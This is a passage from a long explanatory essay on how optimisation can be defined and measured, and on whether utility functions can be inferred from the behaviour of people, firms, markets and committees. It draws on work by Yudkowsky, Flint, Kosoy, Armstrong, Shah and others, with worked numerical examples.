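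His other example, the liver, is harder to exclude. Without a working liver, Filan would earn no money, and it is hard to think of anything it could do that would raise his bank balance much further. A liver is also too complicated to describe as simply as a lid. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. Organisations have many such parts. A country's output would collapse without its electricity grid, but this does not make national output the grid's goal.

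Filan thought a better definition would have to refer to the algorithm a system runs. In a later review of his post, he wrote that to his knowledge nobody had found a definition that avoided the counterexamples and could be used to identify an optimiser from its mechanism. *Defining optimization*, a page by the agent-theory group Dovetail Research, also states that no formal definition is generally accepted.

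### Systems that recover from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint replaced the improbability of an outcome with the ability to reach it from many starting points. He defined an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

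One of his examples is a computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while it runs, the program still reaches the same answer. Another is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. A growing tree counts too, since it can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down.

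Billiard balls do not count as an optimisation process, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not count either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. The capped bottle does not count because its target, "water inside", is no smaller than the set of states it starts from, and because a drop placed outside does not go back in.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets Flint's definition only weakly, because a fence would stop it. Adding a robot that wants the ball at the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the fence. Flint therefore treated optimisation as a matter of degree. He also considered how easily a system can be given a new target. The robot's target could be changed by altering a few memory cells. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells. A firm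 is closer to the robot, since one board resolution may redirect it.

It is less clear which part of such a system is the agent. The robot is separate from the ball it moves, but nothing in the tree corresponds to the robot. Natural selection produced the seed but is not present in the patch of ground where the tree grows, and the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint thought that asking whether the liver is the part that optimises a person's income is like asking which of a planet and its star is "doing the orbiting". He considered the system that optimises income to be the person together with the whole economy, and he recommended giving up the search for an optimiser inside it.

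This deals with the liver, but it makes it harder to tell whether a firm has a utility function, because Flint's definition can show that a firm and its surroundings tend towards high profits without showing that the goal belongs to the firm. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, found no accepted formal way to pick out the entities in even very simple simulated worlds. When two similar structures collide, methods that identify structures one moment at a time leave it unclear which of them survives. Company mergers raise the same question. Biehl proposed looking instead for patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles also meet this criterion, and he did not define the pursuit of goals.

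### Search inside the system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues defined an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition because it does not search, but its designer was, because she searched through possible tools for one that would hold water.

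They used the term *behavioural objective* for what a perfect method of inference would recover from a system's behaviour, much like a revealed utility function. A bottle cap's behavioural objective may be as trivial as the rock's goal of being taken for a rock. They expected systems that search to have more meaningful behavioural objectives, since their actions would look like coherent attempts to move the world in some direction. But they admitted in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Firms give a reason to doubt that it is sufficient. The sales department may search for the plan with the most revenue while the safety department searches for the one with the fewest accidents, and the firm's conduct may follow neither objective.

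Abram Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process tries options, learns how good each is and keeps the best, as when a computer tests many settings for a model. In *control*, the process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course as it flies, and every correction affects what it can do next. It may hit its target without ever comparing two flight paths. Demski thought that plants also pursue complicated goals without any apparent search, and so should not be excluded from the discussion along with bottle caps.

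The two kinds often occur together. A chess program has to win the game it is playing, which is a control problem, and it chooses each move by searching through possible continuations.

The distinction affects how well an observer can measure optimisation. A selection process comes with a list of options and a scoring function, so comparing its choice with a random one is fairly objective. A controller takes a single path, so the observer has to imagine the other paths it could have taken and decide what would count as an unoptimised one, and may have to guess the utility function as well. Demski was not sure that selection and control were two kinds of system. He thought they might be two ways of analysing the same system, one from the inside and one from the outside.

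### Measuring the difference from a default

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) makes the comparison with an unoptimised world explicit. It uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing. Yudkowsky's score then becomes minus the logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If the firm's landlord would have offered it the best site half the time anyway, taking that site scores 1 bit, however many other sites there are.

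They also wanted the score to reflect how much better one outcome is than another. This is difficult because the score should not depend on the arbitrary zero point and unit of a vNM utility function. They tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome and calculating the share of the default total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 5 and 10, the best supplies two thirds of the total. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening reduces that share to about one third, even though nothing about the firm or its prospects has changed.

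A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists six conditions for a good measure. The measure should vary smoothly, stay the same whatever zero point is chosen, stay the same whatever unit is chosen, be zero when expected utility is unchanged, rise whenever expected utility rises, and give an uncertain result the average of its possible scores. The paper proves that any measure meeting all six is expected utility on some scale, with the default set to zero. Such a measure therefore adds little to the utility function that someone must already have supplied.

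Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which they report, drops the condition about averages. It measures optimisation by the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce a result at least as good. Reaching the single best of 1,024 equally likely sites still scores 10 bits, and any change beyond what the result required adds nothing to the score. One reader objected to having the score rise with expected utility at all, because robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may pay less than a menial job but does not obviously take less optimisation.

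*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a default distribution, a value function and a level of power, and returns a new distribution. At zero power, it returns the default unchanged. More power never lowers the expected value, and as power grows without limit, nearly all the probability gathers on states close to the best.

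One such rule, the *Boltzmann optimiser*, multiplies each state's default probability by e^(power × value), then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the paper's railway example, two trains approach a junction. The four possible states are that both trains go straight (value 0.9), only the second turns (0.7), only the first turns (0.4), or both turn and crash (0). If all four are equally likely by default, a power of 10 gives the best state a probability of 88 per cent and the crash about 0.01 per cent.

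If someone wrongly sets the value of the crash at 1 and leaves the rest alone, the same power makes a crash 70 per cent likely. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, and do not rate all states the same, a mistake about a single state can make the worst outcome certain in the limit. Their definition therefore depends heavily on the value function but offers no way to find one. Someone applying it to a society would have to say what the society values before asking how powerfully the society pursues it.

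### A person, a firm, a market and a society

The table applies the three main definitions to systems of increasing size.

| | Yudkowsky: hits a small target in a ranking | Flint: returns to its target when disturbed | Hubinger and colleagues: searches using an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes, for many goals | Yes, together with her surroundings | Yes, when she compares plans |
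| Firm | Yes, often for profit | Yes, until a shock bankrupts it | Yes, if managers score plans against a stated aim |
| Market | Depends on who supplies the ranking | Only in some economies | No, though buyers and sellers may |
| Society | Depends on the ranking, the default and the date | For some targets | Only in parts, such as a planning ministry |

The market is the most disputed case. After a frost destroys part of the tomato crop, the price rises, growers plant more and the price comes down again, much as Flint's definition requires. But the results of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu imply that excess demand can take almost any form, so prices that respond to it need not settle. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed a model economy with three goods in which prices cycle forever. Even where prices do settle, they may settle at different levels if the distribution of wealth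 changes, and the target may be a set of prices that nobody wanted.

Applying Yudkowsky's measure to a market requires a ranking of the states the market could produce. Suppose one state ranks at least as high as another only if it is at least as good for every member of the economy. Then no other state ranks at least as high as a Pareto efficient one, except those that are equally good for every member. Every efficient state would therefore score close to the maximum, including one in which a single person owns almost everything. An analyst can avoid this by ranking states by total output, but the goal is then the analyst's choice.

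The case for calling competition among firms an optimisation process is stronger. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, describes a slow outer process that removes firms through bankruptcy and so limits the faster but possibly misguided planning inside them. This resembles Demski's selection, since the economy tries out firms and discards some. It also resembles control, because people lose real jobs and savings each time a firm fails. The process selects for the ability to stay solvent, which may or may not be good for customers.

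A society has even less opportunity for selection. *Control vs Selection* tentatively suggests that civilisation is best at control. Its example of selection is a device that can teleport someone anywhere in space and back to look for a target. A country cannot try out a constitution for a century and then return to the start, so an observer has only one history to score and has to imagine the default.

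*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that a measure based on ranking states also requires choosing when to read the result, and that there may be no natural time to do so. In a ranking by peacefulness, Europe would have scored far higher in 1913 than in 1916.

### A ranking does not settle choices under risk

Like the job-seeker's ranking of posts, the rankings in these definitions are not enough to predict choices between gambles. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *Optimization* that judging a mind by uncertain outcomes requires a utility function. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Alex Altair used this to distinguish optimisation from agency. He described optimisation as movement up an ordering, and said that only agents need utilities, because they choose between actions with uncertain results. A reader replied that a system could produce an action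 without deciding which of two gambles is better, for example by mixing them and drawing at random. An observer who sees it act therefore can't assume that it compared the gambles.

Unlike a ranking alone, a target set gives an obvious candidate for a vNM utility function, which assigns 1 to every state inside the set and 0 to every state outside. A system that always took the option with the best chance of ending inside would maximise that function, but Flint's definition requires only that the system usually reaches the target set. His builders may reliably finish the house and still prefer a method with a 90 per cent chance of success to one with 95 per cent, because the first method's failures are less dangerous. The ball in the valley doesn't choose between gambles.

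The frequency of outcomes is not always enough to work out the differences in value between states either. Someone who knew that a system was a Boltzmann optimiser, and knew its default, could work out the ratios between those differences from how often each state occurred. But Cross and colleagues' definition also allows an optimiser that goes straight to the best state at any power above zero. An observer could learn from its behaviour which state is best, but nothing about the differences in value between the others.

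Having a vNM utility function also doesn't make something a powerful optimisation process. The job-seeker who ranks every lottery over posts consistently will score no bits if no employer makes her an offer. Conversely, a country that has restored full employment after every recession is a fairly strong optimising system for that target, but we can't tell from its record whether it would accept a one-in-ten risk of a slump for faster growth.

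## Computing a utility function from behaviour, 2014 to 2022

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, like most of its successors, needs someone to supply the goal. In 2014 Vanessa Kosoy, later an AI alignment researcher, proposed using such a measure to infer the goal instead, in comments she wrote as Squark. Her method would score a system's behaviour against every possible utility function and assign the system the one its behaviour serves best. If this worked, it would give a utility function for a person, a committee or a country without anyone having to ask what they wanted.

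### The exchange between Kosoy and Armstrong

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had asked LessWrong readers how they would write a ban on pornography that still allowed erotic art, with rules clear enough for a scriptwriter to know which scenes to cut. He meant this as practice for the harder task of making vague human concepts precise enough for a machine to act on. Kosoy thought a machine would need only one precise concept, "agent with given utility function", and could work out the rest by studying people.

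She imagined a mathematical operator that takes a description of any agent and returns its utility function. The description could be a complete scan of a brain or just a record of behaviour, such as chat logs. The operator would work equally well on an animal, an alien or another machine, because nothing in it would be specific to humans.

Kosoy had already adapted a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007. Their measure is based on how well an agent does on average across all the worlds it might face, with simpler worlds counting for more. Her version was a score I(A, U), the intelligence of agent A as a pursuer of utility function U. Normally one would fix U and compare agents, but she suggested fixing A and looking for the U that gives A the best chance of outscoring an agent drawn at random. The comparison with random agents rules out a function that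 gives every world the top value, because every agent would get the top score under it and none would outscore another.

Armstrong replied that humans "don't follow anything like a utility function", so the operator would be constructing something that isn't there. People's preferences are intransitive and violate independence. They also change over time and under social pressure, and depend on how a question is framed. People care about what they know, even when they can't use it. For example, someone on holiday may pay to find out immediately whether she got a job, even though she can't act on the news until she gets home. Armstrong saw no sign that the brain contains a pure utility function that people follow badly.

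Kosoy answered that someone who makes bad choices can still have a goal. The chess computer Deep Blue often played suboptimal moves, but it is still fair to say that it was trying to win. Someone whose choices go in circles may likewise have consistent values but pursue them imperfectly. If her values drift slowly, she has an approximate utility function, just as she is approximately rational. The holidaymaker's behaviour also fits a utility function, since she is paying to stop feeling nervous about the uncertainty.

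Kosoy also argued against Armstrong using his own suggestion that a machine could repair people's circular preferences by asking them how they would resolve the contradiction. She asked what this question could mean if people had no underlying transitive preferences. One possible answer is that people would form a new preference when asked, in which case the machine would be helping to create their utility function rather than discovering it.

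Armstrong then described a mind in which separate modules favour different options, and a slower, more rational system steps in only to prevent losses. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea, but refuses any swap that would bring back a drink she has already given up. If she starts with coffee, she swaps it for tea, then for milk, and stops there. Starting with milk, she ends up with tea, and starting with tea, she ends up with coffee. Nobody can keep taking her money by leading her around the cycle again and again, but her starting drink determines her final one. Armstrong asked whether Kosoy would say that such people have no preferences.

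Kosoy said that humans have a utility function, and compared them to a chess program that sometimes saves time by following quick rules, such as "check when you can", and at other times searches ten moves ahead. Some of the program's decisions are bad, but its utility function is still based on winning the game.

Without its quick rules, the chess program's search would still aim at checkmate, but without her quick reactions to drinks, the woman would have only a rule against going in circles, which doesn't favour any drink. This difference weakens the comparison. Kosoy's answer therefore works for people whose slower thinking has its own aims, as many people's surely does on many subjects, but it doesn't show that those aims cover everything, as a vNM utility function would have to.

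Another reader asked how anyone would get a utility function from a huge file describing a brain's neurons, even with a simulator that could predict everything the brain would do. Kosoy thought a definition was enough, because a sufficiently capable machine could estimate the function for itself. A different reader objected that many operators of this kind are possible and would give different answers for the same person, so only someone who already understood human values could choose between them. Kosoy replied by asking whether anyone could interpret a machine devoted to making paper clips as wanting anything else.

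Armstrong's last objection was that finding *some* utility function is trivial. In enough detail, a man might be described as strongly preferring to put his left foot forward when he sees a deodorant advertisement on a Tuesday that is a Dutch politician's birthday. Kosoy replied that her utility functions rank possible universes, not individual choices, so there was no such easy way to make an agent look intelligent. But she added that the operator might have to favour simple functions, and that she did not yet have a final formula.

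### Scoring a policy against random ones

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gave the score a more definite form. They state it in terms of losses, which an agent tries to keep low. In terms of utility, it is

g = −log₂(probability that a random policy has at least as much expected utility as the agent's policy).

This resembles Yudkowsky's score, but it counts policies instead of outcomes. It compares the policies by their expected utility, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough to calculate it.

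Suppose a café owner must decide whether to open on Sundays, whether to deliver and whether to advertise. These three yes-or-no choices give eight possible policies, and a random policy is equally likely to be any of them. She opens on Sundays and delivers, but doesn't advertise. The table shows her score against four candidate utility functions.

| Candidate utility function | Policies at least as good as hers | g |
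|---|---|---|
| Profit, if only one policy would earn more | 2 of 8 | 2 bits |
| Free time, if only one policy would leave her less | 7 of 8 | 0.2 bits |
| Every outcome is equally good | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |
| "Open, deliver, don't advertise" is worth 1, anything else 0 | 1 of 8 | 3 bits |

The last function gets the highest score but explains nothing, because any policy, even one the owner chose by tossing coins, scores 3 bits under the function that rewards exactly that policy.

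In 2022 Kosoy used the score in a proposal for a machine that would infer its user's utility function and act on it. This version penalises complicated functions. The probability that an agent has the utility function U is proportional to

2^(g − K(U)),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates U. Every extra bit of g doubles the probability, and every extra bit of description halves it. A table, for example, gets a high g for being exactly the table it is, but the length of its description cancels this out.

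Three choices are too few to establish any goal, because g can't exceed 3 bits and even "profit" takes more than 3 bits to define. Suppose instead that the owner makes 300 yes-or-no choices, that a program for calculating profit takes 100 bits, and that only one policy in 2¹⁵⁰ would earn as much as hers. Profit then has a g of 150 and a net score of 150 − 100 = 50. A function that rewards exactly her 300 choices has a g of 300, but if the choices follow no pattern, listing them also takes about 300 bits. The function's net score is then about zero, so the formula correctly ranks profit higher.

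### Whether the penalty is enough

In an objection to Kosoy's 2022 proposal, a reader of an online summary pointed out that a person's choices follow a pattern, because the same brain produces all of them. If her choices outnumber the bits needed to describe her brain, the selected utility function may be the one that gives 1 to acting exactly as that brain would and 0 to anything else.

Suppose that 1,000 bits are enough to describe everything the café owner would do in any situation. She makes the more profitable choice 89 per cent of the time, and every mistake costs her the same amount. After n choices, only about one policy in 2^(n/2) contains as few mistakes as hers, so profit has a net score of about n/2 − 100. Copying her exactly has a net score of about n − 1,000. After 1,000 choices, profit scores 400 and the copy scores 0. The scores are equal at about 1,800 choices, and after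 3,000 the copy scores 2,000 and profit 1,400. More evidence makes the answer worse, because every mistake counts against profit, while the length of the copy's description is subtracted only once.

A real brain would take far more than 1,000 bits. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, a post on LessWrong, puts the information in a human brain at tens of petabytes, and nobody makes that many deliberate choices in a lifetime. Even so, the problem remains, because a policy also covers what a person would do in situations she never meets, and those outnumber the bits in her brain.

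The objection assumes that all policies are equally likely in the random draw. Kosoy and Appel suggest making simpler policies more likely. The probability of drawing the café owner's policy would then be about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, no matter how many choices it covers. The g for copying her could never be much above 1,000 bits, and the length of its description would cancel those out.

Changing the draw in this way creates another difficulty, though. A short program can combine any utility function with a general method of searching for the best policy. If the search method takes 200 bits to write, a program that maximises profit perfectly takes about 300 bits, so it comes up in the draw with a probability of at least about one in 2³⁰⁰. Since this program does at least as well as the owner, her g for profit can't exceed about 300, and her net score can't exceed about 200. The same limit on the net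 score applies to every other goal and agent. A person's real aim can therefore beat the copy by at most a fixed margin, however much evidence there is.

One way to avoid this is to exclude programs that take too long to run, since searching through every policy for a lifetime would be far too slow. Kosoy's 2022 proposal mentions computing resources as a separate part of the definition of intelligence. With a time limit, the inferred utility function would depend partly on the limit, and there is no obvious way to choose that limit from the agent's behaviour.

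The relative weight of the two parts of the formula is also a choice. The formula's supporters hope that a person's irrational decisions will lower g slightly, because writing them into U as exceptions would lengthen its description by more than it raised g. Counting each bit of description as two bits, or as half a bit, would change which exceptions are worth including. People may also act more effectively towards an aim they would disown than towards one they would endorse. If a man means to write a novel but watches television every evening, "watch television" may be both simpler than "write a novel" and a better fit to his behaviour. Kosoy accepted that the utility function of an imperfect agent is somewhat ambiguous, but suspected that one could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or with a risk-averse rule.

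### Finding the agent in the world

The café example assumes a boundary between the owner and her surroundings. Kosoy and Appel wanted a theory that doesn't assume one. They treat an agent as a program and ask which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world is running a program if the world would have to look different had the program's output been different. Someone who knew enough physics could then, in principle, search the world for programs with high scores. To apply this to a firm, one would first have to find a program that the firm as a whole is running.

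This theory requires an agent's preferences to satisfy the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make the world worse. In a discussion of the paper, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that cares only about its experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. Having both experiences must be at least as good for it as having only one, and no alternative can be worse than having neither. A selfish agent therefore can't consider any outcome worse than death.

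People don't seem to be like this, since they can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel admit the conflict and suggest that humans may not fully think of themselves as physical systems, that something may be wrong with the theory, or that people who prefer death to some fates may be allowing for the possibility that death isn't the end. They also consider simply accepting the principle. A year later, Kosoy still called the conflict the strongest objection to the theory. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to infer human values, because an operator that only considers functions of this kind would misdescribe everyone who would rather die than suffer without end.

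### What perfect behaviour leaves open

Mistakes are not the only obstacle, because even an agent that never makes one leaves much about its goals unknown. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to extract an agent's rewards from its actions. In their setting the agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of an immediate one, and it chooses its actions to maximise the total. They worked out exactly which rewards are consistent with a given policy. For every action a that the agent could have taken instead, the rewards must satisfy

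(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward in each state. P₁ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed actions, Pₐ contains the corresponding probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps taking the observed actions. The condition therefore means that taking a different action, even once, would never lead to states that are worth more on average.

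Suppose a woman owns a flat in town and a cottage by the sea, and decides each month where to spend the next one. If she is in town she moves to the cottage, and once there she stays. Let a month in town have reward t and a month at the cottage reward c, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Her total discounted reward starting at the cottage is c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c, and starting in town it is t + 9c. Her behaviour is optimal if 10c ≥ t + 9c, which simplifies to c ≥ t.

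We learn only that she likes the cottage at least as much as the town. The rewards could be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0, or both 0. Equal rewards would mean that she doesn't care where she lives and that every policy is optimal, so the last case involves more than the usual freedom to choose a utility function's zero point. To exclude it, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that make the observed actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. In the example, this pushes c as high and t as low as the analyst allows, so the analyst still determines the size of the difference.

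An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its utility function than one that always picks the best option, provided the observer knows what kind of mistakes it makes. If the woman always picked the cottage over the town, we could not calculate how much more she valued it. Suppose instead that her chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(value of the option), as with Cross and colleagues' Boltzmann optimiser. If she picks the cottage 73 per cent of the time and the town 27 per cent, the cottage is worth ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1, more to her than the town.

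This difference still combines the pleasure of the coming month with the value of whatever follows it. She might dislike the cottage in March but move there early to be sure of having it in April. Mathematicians showed in 2021 that observing an agent that makes mistakes of this kind with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different surroundings, can separate the two and determine its rewards up to a constant. The result is encouraging, but it requires the rewards to stay the same throughout, and nobody can make a person less patient while keeping all her other values fixed.

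### Utility functions over whole histories

Now suppose the woman moves every month between the cottage and the flat in town. Her moves to town imply that she values it at least as much as the cottage, and her moves back imply the reverse. So c and t must be equal, and the only rewards that fit her behaviour are ones that make her indifferent to where she is. But the obvious explanation is that she likes variety. In that case her utility depends on the sequence of places, which a separate reward for each place cannot express.

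If utility can depend on whole histories, some utility function fits any behaviour, just as a taste for variety can fit a person's changing choices. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, gave a general construction in 2018. For any policy, take the utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which each action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible value, so the policy maximises expected utility. The construction works even for a robot that only twitches, or an agent that always chooses the action whose name comes first in the alphabet.

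Shah's utility function covers every situation the system could meet, unlike one that rewards only the actual history of the world, so no further observation of the system's behaviour could contradict it. He concluded that the vNM axioms alone don't imply that a system pursues goals in any interesting sense. To infer that it does, we need a further assumption, for example that its utility function is simple.

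Shah's construction also weakens Kosoy's reply about the deodorant advertisement, which was that her utility functions are safe from trivial solutions because they rank universes. A description of a universe includes what the agents in it do, so a utility function over universes can reward any behaviour. The complexity penalty has to exclude such functions, and it has the difficulties that the café owner illustrates.

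Restricting utility to states would avoid the problem, but would also exclude reasonable preferences. Someone may care about keeping a promise or taking turns, and both depend on what happened earlier. The description of each state could include the relevant past, so that "at the cottage after a month in town" is a different state from "at the cottage after a month there". But someone would then have to decide how much of the past to include, and including all of it brings back Shah's construction.

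### Separating goals from errors

An observer who accepts that people make mistakes has to infer those mistakes along with their goals. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* starts with the simplest approach, which is to assume that people optimise perfectly and look for the simplest utility function that explains their behaviour. The post argues that this function would include people's biases among their values. For example, a machine that acted on it would deliberately preserve confirmation bias, as though people wanted to ignore evidence against their opinions.

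The post then suggests weakening the assumed optimiser by building in all the biases psychologists know about. The utility function no longer has to account for those biases, but any bias psychologists have missed still ends up in it, perhaps permanently. Ideally, the machine would discover the biases itself from enough data.

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations is enough to infer what an irrational agent wants. They attribute a person's behaviour to a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. If a man opens a bottle of wine and finishes it, he may be a good planner who wanted the whole bottle, or a weak-willed one who wanted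 a single glass.

For any policy whatever, at least three strange explanations also fit:

- The person plans perfectly, and wants only to do exactly what the policy prescribes.
- The person plans as badly as possible, always choosing the worst option, and wants only to avoid doing what the policy prescribes.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

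A preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude these strange ones. Any planner and reward function that together produce the policy contain all the information needed to reconstruct it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. Each strange explanation consists of the policy plus a few fixed lines of instructions, so the sensible explanation can be simpler by at most a small constant. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably more complicated, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are errors.

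The second explanation is an extreme case of a more general ambiguity. If an explanation fits, so does one that reverses everything the person wants and has the planner reverse it back. The behaviour of the paper-clip machine in Kosoy's question is therefore also consistent with wanting as few paper clips as possible and always choosing the worst action for that goal.

Watching someone in more situations can narrow down the possibilities that Ng and Russell's condition leaves open. The woman with the cottage, for example, would reveal more about her tastes if she also had to choose among hotels. But more observation can't separate a person's goals from their errors, because the three strange explanations already account for what the person would do in every possible situation.

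### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that separating goals from errors requires what they call normative assumptions about which is which, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from observed behaviour alone. People nonetheless seem to work out what others want fairly well.

Kosoy's score includes one such assumption, that an agent achieves its own goals better than most random policies would. This excludes the reversed paper-clip machine, because no policy produces more paper clips than the machine's, so its g for the goal of making few paper clips is zero. It also excludes the person who wants nothing, for whom every policy is equally good. Of the three strange explanations, only the first still has a high g, which is why the score depends so heavily on the complexity penalty. The assumption is reasonable for most people most of the time. But it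 would fail for a nervous speaker who always tries to charm his audience and always irritates them, since he would be scored as skilled at irritating people.

Another approach is to learn about people's errors where their goals are already known. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* proposes paying a representative sample of people to perform tasks with simple goals, recording them in great detail, and using their shortfalls to build a model of human decision-making. One could then apply the model where the goals are unknown. According to the post, it is doubtful that anyone could collect enough data to be sure the model was complete. The method also assumes that the participants really wanted to achieve the goals they were given, and that people make the same kinds of mistakes with their marriages and careers as with paid tasks.

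An observer could also treat regret as evidence of a mistake. If the man with the wine says the next morning that he wishes he had stopped at one glass, we might trust what he says over what he did. Most people would probably accept this rule, although people sometimes express regret only to be polite, and may sincerely regret a choice that was right.

Two systems can behave identically for different reasons, so looking inside an agent provides evidence beyond its behaviour. Deep Blue's programmers could point to the part of the program that scored positions. In a brain or a company, someone would first have to decide which parts represent goals and which carry them out, and that decision also depends on an assumption about what a goal is.

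Even a slightly wrong assumption about how an agent chooses can lead to very large errors in the rewards an observer infers, as Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2024. Later that year they studied agents that, apparently like most people, don't discount the future at a constant rate. They showed that such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its rewards to determine which policy would be best for it. The village council that averaged Ada's patience with Bram's impatience also discounts at a changing rate, so even a complete record of its decisions might not show what it should do about the wood.

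## Treating humankind as one agent in order to learn its values, 2004 to 2024

Value extraction means working out what a person or group values from data about them, so that another agent, such as a machine, can act on those values. Inferring one person's goals already requires assumptions about which of her choices were mistakes. To infer humankind's values, a researcher could study people individually and look for agreement among them, or treat everything humankind has done as the behaviour of a single agent. The two methods may give very different results, because humankind has fought wars that hardly anyone wanted.

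### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky asked what a very powerful machine should aim for if its makers don't trust their own moral opinions. His answer starts with individuals, whose decisions can differ from what he calls their *volition*. For example, Fred might ask for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. His volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

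To extrapolate people's volition, the machine would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". For example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. He included growing up together because people change one another's minds, and predicting what each would conclude alone would miss some of the influences that make them kinder.

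The prediction may not give a clear answer. Yudkowsky used *spread* for cases where a person's wishes could develop in several ways, and *muddle* for cases where they contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. He used *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

The machine would then look for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone towards one particular future, and it would leave the options open where wishes diverged. While writing the paper, Yudkowsky came to doubt that these rules belonged in the starting procedure,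 because they might make it too hard for people to agree on a better procedure.

Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't assume that humankind has a utility function. People's extrapolated wishes might converge on ending malaria but not on whether most people should live in cities, in which case humankind's preferences would be incomplete. If the wishes were too chaotic to combine, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail "visibly and safely". An attempt to infer a utility function from humankind's conduct wouldn't visibly fail, because some utility function fits any conduct.

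Coherence does, though, require comparing how strongly different people want things, which vNM utilities don't allow. The machine needs that comparison to decide that 10 per cent of people outweigh 60 per cent.

### Inferring a committee's utility function

Kosoy's method, which looks for the utility function that an agent's behaviour serves best, could in principle apply directly to a group. In about 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked her, in an online discussion, what utility function it would assign to a committee. He thought the right answer was some kind of bargain among the members, and he didn't see how looking for the preferences the committee satisfied most effectively would find it.

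Kosoy replied with a short derivation, which assumes that the members choose one policy together. Each policy gives every member some expected utility, so with two members it can be drawn as a point on a graph, with one member's expected utility on each axis. If the committee can choose between policies at random, it can reach every point on the straight line between any two policies. The reachable points therefore form a convex set, a shape without dents or holes.

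If the committee's policy is Pareto efficient, its point lies on the outer edge of this shape, and one can draw a straight line through it with no reachable point beyond. The slope of the line gives the members' weights. With n members, there are weights c₁, …, cₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that no available policy gives a higher expected value of

c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ.

The committee therefore behaves as if it were maximising this sum. Usually many other functions would explain the same policy. Kosoy suggested picking one from the middle of the range of these functions, and expected the range to narrow as the committee's decisions became more complex.

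Suppose Ada and Bram form a committee and can choose a, b or c from the table, or pick between them at random. They choose c.

| Option | Ada's utility | Bram's utility | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| d | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| e | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If Ada's weight is w, option a is worth w to the committee, b is worth 1 − w, and c is worth 0.6 whatever the weights. Any w from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore explains the choice of c. If option d then becomes available, c is still best with equal weights, but d is better if Ada's weight is 0.6. The committee's earlier choice doesn't show which it would prefer. This matters for a powerful machine acting on the committee's behalf, because it would have many options that the committee never had.

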